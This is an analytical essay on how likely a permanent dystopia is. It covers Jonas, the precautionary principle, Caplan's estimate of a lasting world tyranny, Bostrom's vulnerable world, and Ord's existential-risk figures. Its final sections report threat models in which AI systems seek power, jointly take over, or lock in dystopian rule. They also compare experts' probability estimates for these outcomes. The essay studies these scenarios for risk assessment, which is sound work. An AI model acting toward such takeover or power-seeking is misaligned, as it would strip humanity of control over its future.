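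The word "essence" extends the prohibition to dystopias. A future in which everyone survives but loses what makes them human would violate it. Jonas thought that people discover what they value by imagining its loss, so they can learn from a scenario even if it is only possible. Readers who recoil from Huxley's contented citizens learn that they care about more than contentment. Nordmann could accept this use of fear. But Jonas also wanted the fear to guide action, and that requires a reason to act on one frightening scenario rather than another.

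The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people make a prophecy of doom "to avert its coming", and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. Such prophecies are hard to score fairly. A prophet who gives a disaster a 90 percent chance, and thereby persuades people to prevent it, receives a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Someone who made the same forecast and was simply wrong would receive the same score.

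The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, working with Alexei Grinbaum, tried to make predictions that account for the predictors' own influence on the future. Schummer and Baird (2004), introducing their work on nanotechnology, report that the two reject both forecasting and scenario analysis because these methods overlook that influence. Their alternative, which they call "prophecy", takes into account what the prophets understand and do.

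Warning people about a dystopia can change its probability, which makes an accurate warning difficult to give. Suppose that a dystopia has a 40 percent chance if nobody warns of it, and that people respond in proportion to the warning, so that announcing a probability p reduces the true chance to 0.4 × (1 − p). The only announcement that stays accurate once people hear it is about 29 percent, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.29) is also about 0.29. Announcing 100 percent would reduce the chance to zero, so the most effective warning would be false. A forecaster in this position has to choose between reporting the probability accurately and reducing it as much as possible. The false warning would also work only while people trusted the forecaster.

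Giving extra weight to bad news can also distort beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that systematically discounting reassuring evidence damages science and may eventually do more harm than good. One reply is that regulators, whose job is to avoid harm, may use different standards from scientists, whose job is to find the truth. This seems right, but it means regulators should apply their caution when deciding what to do, without biasing the probability estimate.

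Remedies can also be dangerous, which is a bigger problem for Jonas. He suggested that a benign tyranny, perhaps supported by a "noble lie", might be necessary to halt ecological disaster. Dinneen reads this as a further warning, meant to make people change voluntarily while they still can. Even on that reading, Jonas's rule gives no guidance when one prophecy of doom concerns a technology and another concerns the regime that would suppress it. The same conflict arises if people create a world government as a precaution, which is the danger behind Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a lasting world tyranny.

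### The precautionary principle

Jonas's ideas helped lay the foundations of the precautionary principle, which in its loosest form means "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two influential versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, from a United Nations conference on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

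The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers weak versions of the principle, like the Rio Declaration's, obviously sensible, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He objects to strong versions, which require regulation whenever a harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is costly. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a principle that rules out any option with a possible harm rules out every option, including doing nothing.

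Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, they tend to think of nature as benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Partly because of novels, people can picture a surveillance state much more easily than the patients who would have lived if a treatment had reached them.

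Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006 that avoids much of this objection. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein examines the proposal in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) and repeats Gardiner's illustration, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the probabilities, most people would choose B, which is the maximin choice.

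Maximin gives absurd advice in other cases, such as refusing a likely fortune to avoid a slightly worse disappointment. Gardiner therefore adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and recommends maximin only when all of them hold:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results;
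- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Some economists deny that the lack of probabilities is ever a real obstacle, because people's choices always reveal some credence. *‘We simply do not know’* replies that the choices of Sunstein's two Labradors also reveal credences about cars and strangers, but those credences aren't a sound basis for policy. It also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could certainly be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on that number.

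Elster's example applies to estimates of permanent dystopia. A betting price can show what someone believes without showing that the belief is well supported. But total ignorance is rare, as *‘We simply do not know’* also points out. People can often defend a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, even when they cannot defend any single figure within it. If the range is narrow enough, maximin may be the wrong rule, because it ignores the information in the range.

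### A medical implant that might enable permanent surveillance

Suppose a brain implant can cure severe paralysis and depression, but there is a small, unknown chance that governments will eventually make everyone get one and use it to monitor them permanently. Regulators can ban the implant or permit it.

The strong precautionary principle forbids permitting the technology, because permanent surveillance is possible. It also forbids banning the technology, because patients would go on suffering and some would die. A worldwide ban might also require intrusive inspections, as Joy's relinquishment would have, and the inspectors' powers could outlast their purpose. Sunstein's objection to the strong principle therefore succeeds in this case.

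Gardiner's principle doesn't recommend a ban, because it requires regulators to care little about the potential gains, and they plainly do care about the medical ones. Its other conditions may be met. The probability is unknown, and permanent surveillance is unacceptable. Whether it is realistic depends on whether the implant could transmit the necessary information and whether a government could force people to keep it. A defender of the ban could adopt the economist Jonathan Aldred's suggestion that "caring little" means that no gain could compensate for the worst outcome. The regulators would then have to tell patients that no number of cures could justify any realistic risk of permanent surveillance.

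Invented values make the choice clearer. Let the cures be worth +10, permanent surveillance −1,000, and a ban 0. If p is the chance that permitting the implant leads to permanent surveillance, the expected value of permitting it is

10(1 − p) − 1,000p

which is positive only if p is below about 1 percent. Maximin chooses the ban whatever p is, because 0 is better than −1,000. So does minimax regret, a rule that minimises the largest gap between what people get and what they could have got. Banning a harmless implant costs 10, while permitting a disastrous one costs 1,000. Even a rule that counts missed benefits can therefore favour a ban if it ignores probability.

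Regulators also have options between a ban and unrestricted use. Suppose they permit only implants that cannot transmit data, and this loses a fifth of the medical benefit but removes nine tenths of the risk.

| Chance of permanent surveillance under free use | Expected value of a ban | Expected value of free use | Expected value of restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | +9.0 | +7.9 |
| 1% | 0 | −0.1 | +7.0 |
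| 5% | 0 | −40.5 | +3.0 |
| 10% | 0 | −91.0 | −2.1 |

Restricted use is the best of the three whenever the risk under free use lies between about 0.2 and 7.9 percent, so regulators who cannot say whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent can still make a good decision. Searching for a restriction like this may be more useful than trying to settle the exact probability. *There is no core to precaution* supports this broader approach by arguing, against Gardiner, that precaution consists of many different practices and that no single decision rule captures it.

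These results depend heavily on the invented values. If permanent surveillance were a hundred times worse, restricted use would be better than a ban only when the risk under free use was below about 0.08 percent. The nine-tenths reduction in risk also depends on the restriction lasting, and a government that wanted surveillance might repeal it.

### How low a probability can be, and who has to show it

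The probability below which people can ignore a scenario depends on what they would give up by responding to it. In the example, a complete ban sacrifices cures worth 10 and makes sense only if the risk is above about 1 percent. A study that takes resources worth 0.01 and would remove a tenth of the risk is worth doing at a risk of just 0.01 percent. Nordmann therefore has to accept that some scenarios deserve modest attention long before anyone has shown them to be likely. Roache, in turn, has to accept that the most frightening scenario may still deserve little work if its probability is low enough or nothing useful can be done yet.

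Sunstein makes a similar allowance for small risks. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public warnings, and still stronger evidence regulation. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but attractive under a few conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. By 2024 he considered strong protective measures reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those involving AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

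Jonas and Gardiner also need a lower limit on how likely a catastrophe must be. *‘We simply do not know’* imagines a society facing as many as a thousand possible catastrophes whose probabilities it doesn't know. If the society paid whatever it took to eliminate each of them, it might run out of money before dealing with ordinary dangers that were 90 percent likely. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires some of the judgement about likelihood that maximin was supposed to avoid.

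The philosopher David Resnik offers a way to apply the requirement without a precise probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy with known cases or a hypothesis that fits what people already know. A threat can meet this standard and still be extremely improbable. To give regulators much reason to act on the implant, a critic would need to explain how it could reveal what people think or feel, how a government could make everyone wear it, and why they couldn't later remove it.

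Once a critic has offered a plausible explanation, part of the burden should move to the developers. Sunstein's 2003 article notes Jonathan Wiener's argument that the people proposing an activity are best placed to produce the information regulators need. The implant's makers know what it records and whether it can transmit, so they should have to disclose this and let outsiders check it. But nobody could prove that no government will ever misuse the device, so requiring developers to prove it would amount to a ban. Anyone who wants an outright ban should have to show that the risk is high enough to justify the lost cures, that milder restrictions would fail, and that enforcing the ban wouldn't create a lasting system of surveillance.

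## Bryan Caplan's 5 percent chance of a lasting world tyranny

Joy's inspections and a worldwide ban on brain implants could both lead to a lasting tyranny while preventing some other harm. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Caplan's estimate does not include the risk of human extinction.

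Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, as the governments of Stalin, Hitler and Mao did. Because people don't want to change so radically, these regimes relied on an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the press, the army and the economy. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan's estimate excludes ordinary dictatorships, which he calls authoritarian, and tyrannies that last only a few centuries.

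### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, but Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, Mao's system began to loosen soon after his death in 1976, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991. Caplan attributes their end to foreign enemies, the need to replace leaders, and the new leaders' loss of belief. If something inherent in totalitarianism made it collapse, there would be little reason to worry about a thousand-year version.

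Foreign enemies destroyed Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life.

The Soviet Union changed course because of the leaders who followed Stalin. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised loyal communists. Khrushchev's successors suppressed discussion of Stalin's tyranny, but veterans of the Stalin years grew old, and in 1985 the party appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands and made ideology much less important in daily life. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

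Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so the systems' failures alone don't explain why they changed. Caplan concludes that the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system.

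A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk.

### How a future regime could last

A totalitarian world government would escape this choice. No freer country would exist to disillusion its elite or invade it, and its economy could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone else's. Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century. The main danger to them would be a region breaking away, liberalising, and making the rest look bad.

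A world government would still need new leaders, and Caplan worries most about technologies that would make succession safer for the regime. It might use brain scans to expose secret sceptics before they rose through the party, and genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically. A bolder regime might breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. With life extension, a leader might hardly ever need a successor. Caplan finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

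Drugs or genetic engineering could also make terror unnecessary by making people want whatever the government asked of them. Caplan's 5 percent estimate therefore seems to include worlds like Huxley's as well as Orwell's.

Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance to make totalitarianism last longer. It would help the police find dissidents, but after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand of them a year. The sceptics who mattered were inside the party and kept quiet until they were in charge. Caplan's argument seems too dismissive, because a regime could watch its own officials as closely as anyone else, and few people could hide their opinions from constant monitoring for a whole career.

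Caplan expects any world government to form peacefully. The European Union has moved old enemies perhaps halfway to a common government, other regions might copy it, and the resulting unions might merge. Fear of shared dangers such as terrorism and climate change would make this more likely. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would remain as a safety valve.

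Bostrom had also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subdue the rest. Caplan considered this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Forethought's coup scenarios are most worrying if the opposite is true and one AI project gets far ahead of the others. If that can happen, Caplan gave too little weight to an important route to tyranny in his 5 percent estimate. He may still disagree, since the host of a later 80,000 Hours interview introduced him as sceptical that AI would bring extreme, rapid change.

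### The numbers and what they imply

Caplan admits that his figures involve guesswork, but he argues that explicit probabilities make disagreements clearer than words like "serious" do. He gives five.

| Assumption | Chance of a lasting world tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
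| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The law of total probability connects these figures. An overall probability has to equal the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by the chance that its condition holds. Let *a* be the chance that the number of countries falls to one, *b* the chance that it does not fall, and *c* the chance that it falls but stops above one. Caplan gives no probability of tyranny for the case in between, so call it *x*. Then

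0.05 = 0.25*a* + 0.001*b* + *xc*

None of the terms can be negative, so 0.25*a* is at most 0.05, and *a* is at most 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. So anyone who accepts both the 5 and the 25 percent must believe there is at most about a 20 percent chance that the world will be reduced to one country.

The chance could be lower. Suppose *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 50 percent and *c* is 40 percent. The first two terms then contribute 2.55 percentage points, and *x* has to be about 6 percent to bring the total to 5 percent. If "world government" is taken literally, though, a single one can't exist alongside other independent countries, so *x* is zero and *a* has to be almost exactly 20 percent. But the 0.1 percent should then be zero too, so Caplan may have meant to include worlds like Orwell's, with several tyrannies.

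The five figures are coherent, since some values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *x* satisfy the equation. They are harder to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where Caplan writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means at least 50 percent, and world government means a single country, the chance of tyranny is at least 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5 percent. To keep the overall figure at 5 percent, he would have to cut the 25 percent to 10 percent or less. A loose world government that left countries formally independent would remove the conflict, but he doesn't say he expects one.

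The genetic figures are also consistent. If cheap screening were certain to arrive, with a 71 percent chance that governments would leave it to parents and a 29 percent chance that they would regulate it heavily, the overall risk would be about 5 percent (0.71 × 3 + 0.29 × 10 ≈ 5).

Caplan defends the gap between 3 and 10 percent in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. He argues that parents want different things for their children, so their choices would lead to a healthier and smarter version of today's varied population. A government, by contrast, might start by screening out violent temperaments and later screen for conformity. But many parents might also want obedient children, and a later regime could take over techniques that private clinics had perfected.

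A world in which governments leave parents alone is probably freer in other ways, so regulation may not account for all of the difference between 3 and 10 percent. Similarly, the difference between 0.1 and 25 percent may partly reflect the kind of world in which countries would unite, rather than the effect of uniting.

### What evidence could support the estimate

Nobody will be able to score this forecast for about a thousand years, so any support has to come from history. Caplan concedes that there are few cases, and that the Soviet bloc's collapses were so closely connected that they effectively count as one. If Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China had each had a 25 percent chance of lasting, there would still have been a 42 percent chance that all three ended (0.75³). If each had had a 1 percent chance, that figure would have been 97 percent. The fact that all three ended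 is therefore only weak evidence against a chance as high as 25 percent. All three regimes also had freer neighbours, which a world government would not have.

Historians could narrow the range a little by studying how often federations of formerly independent states lose their democracy and how isolated regimes replace their leaders. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, which suggests that a closed totalitarian state can manage a succession. When Caplan previewed his argument on the economics website Econlib in 2005, a reader, Tim Worstall, mentioned ancient Egypt as a state that had lasted thousands of years without outside pressure to change. But Egypt's kings lacked Stalin's means of controlling daily life, so Egypt is better evidence that authoritarian rule can last, which Caplan already accepts.

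### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If Caplan is right, countries have a strong reason not to unite. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes circumstances in which countries might be devastated if they stay separate. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back.

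Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a small fraction of people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

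The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
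- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Bostrom distinguishes several ways a technology could cause devastation, which need different remedies.

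| Danger | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| Many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
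| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that everyone exercises it |

Preventive policing might use a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would search the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers could send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 percent of its GDP. Such a system would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to act after a dangerous discovery, so they might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that a future ruler could simply switch on.

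Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The more probable the hypothesis, the stronger the case for surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't conclude that governments should adopt them, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He also shares Caplan's main fear, that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

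### How much a world state would have to prevent

Suppose that Caplan's figures measure the effect of going from many countries to one, and that a thousand-year tyranny and a civilisation-ending catastrophe are equally bad. Unification raises the chance of tyranny from 0.1 to 25 percent, so to break even it has to reduce the chance of catastrophe over the same period by 24.9 percentage points. A reduction from 40 to 10 percent would be more than enough. But if the risk of catastrophe without unification is below about 25 percent, then on these assumptions a single world state would add more risk than it removed, even if it prevented every catastrophe.

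Leslie's estimate is high enough to justify the trade, provided a world state would remove about half the extinction risk. He puts that risk at 30 percent within five centuries, and the same risk over the next five would bring the total to 51 percent (1 − 0.7²).

The result also depends on how bad tyranny is relative to the catastrophe. If it is *r* times as bad, the necessary reduction is 24.9*r* points. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *r* greater than one. If *r* is above about 4, the necessary reduction exceeds 100 points, which no amount of protection can achieve. Most people would probably consider a thousand years of world tyranny more than four times as bad as a decade-long economic collapse. So a single world state makes sense only for preventing catastrophes far worse than Bostrom's minimum, or a long series of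 them.

A world state that became totalitarian might also be bad at protecting people. Caplan points out that officials in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He grants that totalitarian governments do well at tasks that need only force and resources, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast.

Bostrom thinks careful design could reduce the chance of tyranny. A surveillance system could require several independent bodies to approve its use and reveal only the information needed for each decision. He adds that a well-intentioned project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a crisis. If so, the risk of tyranny without such a project is higher than it looks, so building one would add less risk than it seems to.

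Other options stop short of a single state. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that many independent states carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a 0.1 percent risk of tyranny, that strict treaties on a few technologies change these risks to 12 and 1 percent, and that one government changes them to 5 and 25 percent. The combined risks are then about 20, 13 and 30 percent, so the treaties are the best choice. Bostrom warns that such limited measures cover only some of the dangers and might not work for long.

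### Whether global government would lower the total risk

Some people who value liberty think the danger may leave no alternative to close monitoring. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Huemer (2020) argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and out of 8 billion people, somebody will want to. Governments can't ban every dangerous technology in advance if they can't foresee them all. Defence also tends to cost more than attack. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, because missiles were cheaper than defences against them. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better solution.

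The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving in this direction. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. The lack of a trend is only somewhat reassuring, because a black ball could appear without one.

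*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Bostrom's urn to argue that a global surveillance state would probably increase the total risk. Its model assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, as a vaccine might be for an engineered virus. Under that assumption, faster progress makes people safer because they are more likely to draw both at once. For example, if people draw ten balls one at a time, a particular black ball comes out before its antidote 50 percent of the time. If they draw five at a time, the two come out together about 44 percent of the time, and the black ball comes out first about 28 percent of the time.

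A government that restricted invention would also delay antidotes. According to the essay, it would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI so that it could stay in control. It would also suppress dissent and probably end up serving narrow interests. In the essay's account, states have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale, since the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity.

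One reader objected that inventing an antidote is different from deploying it, because a terrorist may need to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. The essay's author replied that a technology counts as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball when both appear together. This definition answers the objection to the model but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. The reader also suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a dangerous period, which would make it less of a threat than permanent surveillance.

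Another reader complained that the essay attacks a recommendation Bostrom never made, since his case for mass surveillance depends on a particular kind of black ball existing. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the author's main point that even if such a black ball exists, a state powerful enough to stop it might use that power badly.

Tyranny could also make catastrophe more likely by creating people who want one. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes resisting totalitarianism and mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid developing those likely to destroy civilization.

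A novel is weak evidence for the effect, which may be small even if it is real. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would prevent a disaster in at most about 7.5 percent of cases (log 2 / log 10,000). Doubling the number of willing people would increase the risk by a similarly small amount.

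Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he thinks people reach that conclusion too easily, because few problems in history turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He finds it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of other disasters might persuade countries to unite, and that their union might then become totalitarian.

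Even so, Caplan wrote on Econlib in August 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of such a tyranny, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously. That fits his estimate, since 5 percent spread over a thousand years is only about half a percent per century. The expected harm to humanity is still enormous. If 8 billion people lived under the tyranny at any one time, a thousand years of it would mean 8 trillion years of human life, and a 5 percent chance of that is an expected 400 billion years.

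## Where dystopia sits in the totals of Toby Ord and Paul Christiano

Caplan estimated the probability of a lasting tyranny separately. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Paul Christiano each estimated the total probability of several kinds of disaster, without saying how much of that total is dystopia. Their figures set limits on the probability of dystopia, but the limits are wide and depend heavily on how people would live after an AI takeover.

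### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

In an enforced dystopia, a few people want the system and impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *1984* or Caplan's world tyranny. North Korea is arguably a local example.

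An undesired dystopia is a system that nobody wants but nobody can escape alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the shocks, but the others will kill anyone who stops. The competition between firms and states that Kulveit and colleagues describe could trap people in a similar way.

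Most people in a desired dystopia want it, as they do in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom imagines a stranger case, in which people hand over more and more of the world to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, leaving a brilliant civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

Like Bostrom's crunches and shrieks, Ord's dystopias include futures in which nobody lives badly. One is the unconscious civilisation, though it is more like extinction than dystopia. If everyone permanently lived as well as the luckiest people do today, they would probably not consider their world a dystopia. Classical utilitarians, who judge a future by its total happiness, might still count it as one, because technology could have made life much better.

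### The row that contains dystopia

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. These are his main estimates for individual risks. "Unaligned" AI roughly means AI whose goals conflict with what people want.

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
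| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

If the risks are independent, they combine to about 18 percent, which is close enough to 1 in 6 given how much Ord rounded.

Ord includes dystopia in his row for other risks, which he puts at 1 in 50 in total. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists the other four risks in that row as nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord doesn't divide the 1 in 50 among the five. Their average is 1 in 250, so by his estimates at least one of them must be at least four times as dangerous as nuclear war. Aird suggests that dystopia and nanotechnology may be the largest of the five.

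If dystopia accounts for an average share of the row's risk, its chance is 0.4 percent per century, close to the half a percent that Caplan's estimate implies. The chance rises to about 2 percent if dystopia accounts for nearly the whole row.

The chance of dystopia could be higher than 2 percent, because other rows could also include dystopias. Ord writes that an AI takeover need not kill everyone and might lock in a dystopian future. An unforeseen technology might do the same. Adding those two rows to the 2 percent gives a maximum of about 15 percent, so the table is compatible with any chance of dystopia from well under 1 percent to about 15 percent.

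Aird also points out that Ord never says exactly what the AI row includes. Ord concentrates on AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future. An AI system that obeys a dictator isn't unaligned in the usual sense, though it might produce the worst dystopia. If Ord left such cases out of the table, his 1 in 6 estimate is too low by his own standards.

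The figures already include humanity's expected response. Ord expects people to take these risks more seriously as they grow, so his 1 in 6 is lower than it would be if he assumed nobody would change course. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. If we can expect people to do more than that, someone using Ord's approach will report a lower figure than someone assuming business as usual, even if the two agree about everything.

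### Ord's later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed what had changed since the book. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while pandemics and AI had seen both good and bad developments. For AI, language models had learned a great deal about human values from what people write, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. He gave no new figures, explaining that he had rounded the old ones heavily and that "none of them have moved that far". He didn't discuss dystopia separately.

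One part of the AI estimate, the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, may need more revision than that. AGI means AI with the full range of human abilities. Ord put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1 in 5 if AGI arrives this century, so his overall figure of 1 in 10 implies about a 50 percent chance that it does. Someone who accepts the 1 in 5 but is now almost certain that AGI will arrive this century would put the overall figure at nearly 20 percent.

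Toby Ord said in a podcast interview, *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), that the case for AI risk had become less speculative, and he described four main dangers. AI systems might take over, people might use AI to seize power, AI advice might help someone build a weapon that kills everyone, or AI systems might gradually earn most of the world's income and end up with most of its power. All of these except the weapon could leave people alive in a dystopia. Ord said he did not know which danger was greatest, and that some attempts to solve one make others worse.

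### Objections to Ord's numbers

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For the row containing dystopia, which he puts at 1 in 50, the range is about 0.7 to 6 percent. Aird found this surprisingly precise for such a difficult subject and thought that even the order of magnitude might be uncertain. One reader replied that Ord had probably rounded to the nearest power of ten, which produces errors of up to a factor of about three (√10 ≈ 3.2). This may explain figures like 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 50 isn't a power of ten. The reply also doesn't address whether Ord had enough evidence for his estimates.

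James Fodor objected in 2020 that Ord never explains how he derived the figures, so nobody can check them. Fodor offered his own estimate for AI, which multiplies the chances of four steps:

- AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives within a century (50 percent);
- it becomes able to take over (10 percent);
- it has a reason to take over (10 percent);
- it causes extinction or keeps permanent control in a way that greatly reduces humanity's potential (10 percent).

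The product is 0.05 percent, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor's figure for engineered pandemics was more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with several of the AI steps. His own figures for them gave about 1 percent, but he thought Fodor had described the wrong scenario by imagining a single AI system. Shah gave a 10 percent chance that many AI systems would seek power and take it by working together. He multiplied this by an 80 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives and a near certainty that the takeover would last, for a total of about 8 percent, close to Ord's.

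Fodor and Shah's disagreement about the last step matters most for dystopia. Fodor argued that an intelligent system's goals can change, just as evolution does not fix people's goals, so AI rule might not remain oppressive. Shah replied that a system hostile enough to subjugate people would have a less than 1 percent chance of later changing in a way that freed them. Replacing Fodor's 10 percent for this step with Shah's 99 percent, while keeping his other estimates, raises Fodor's total about tenfold, to 0.5 percent.

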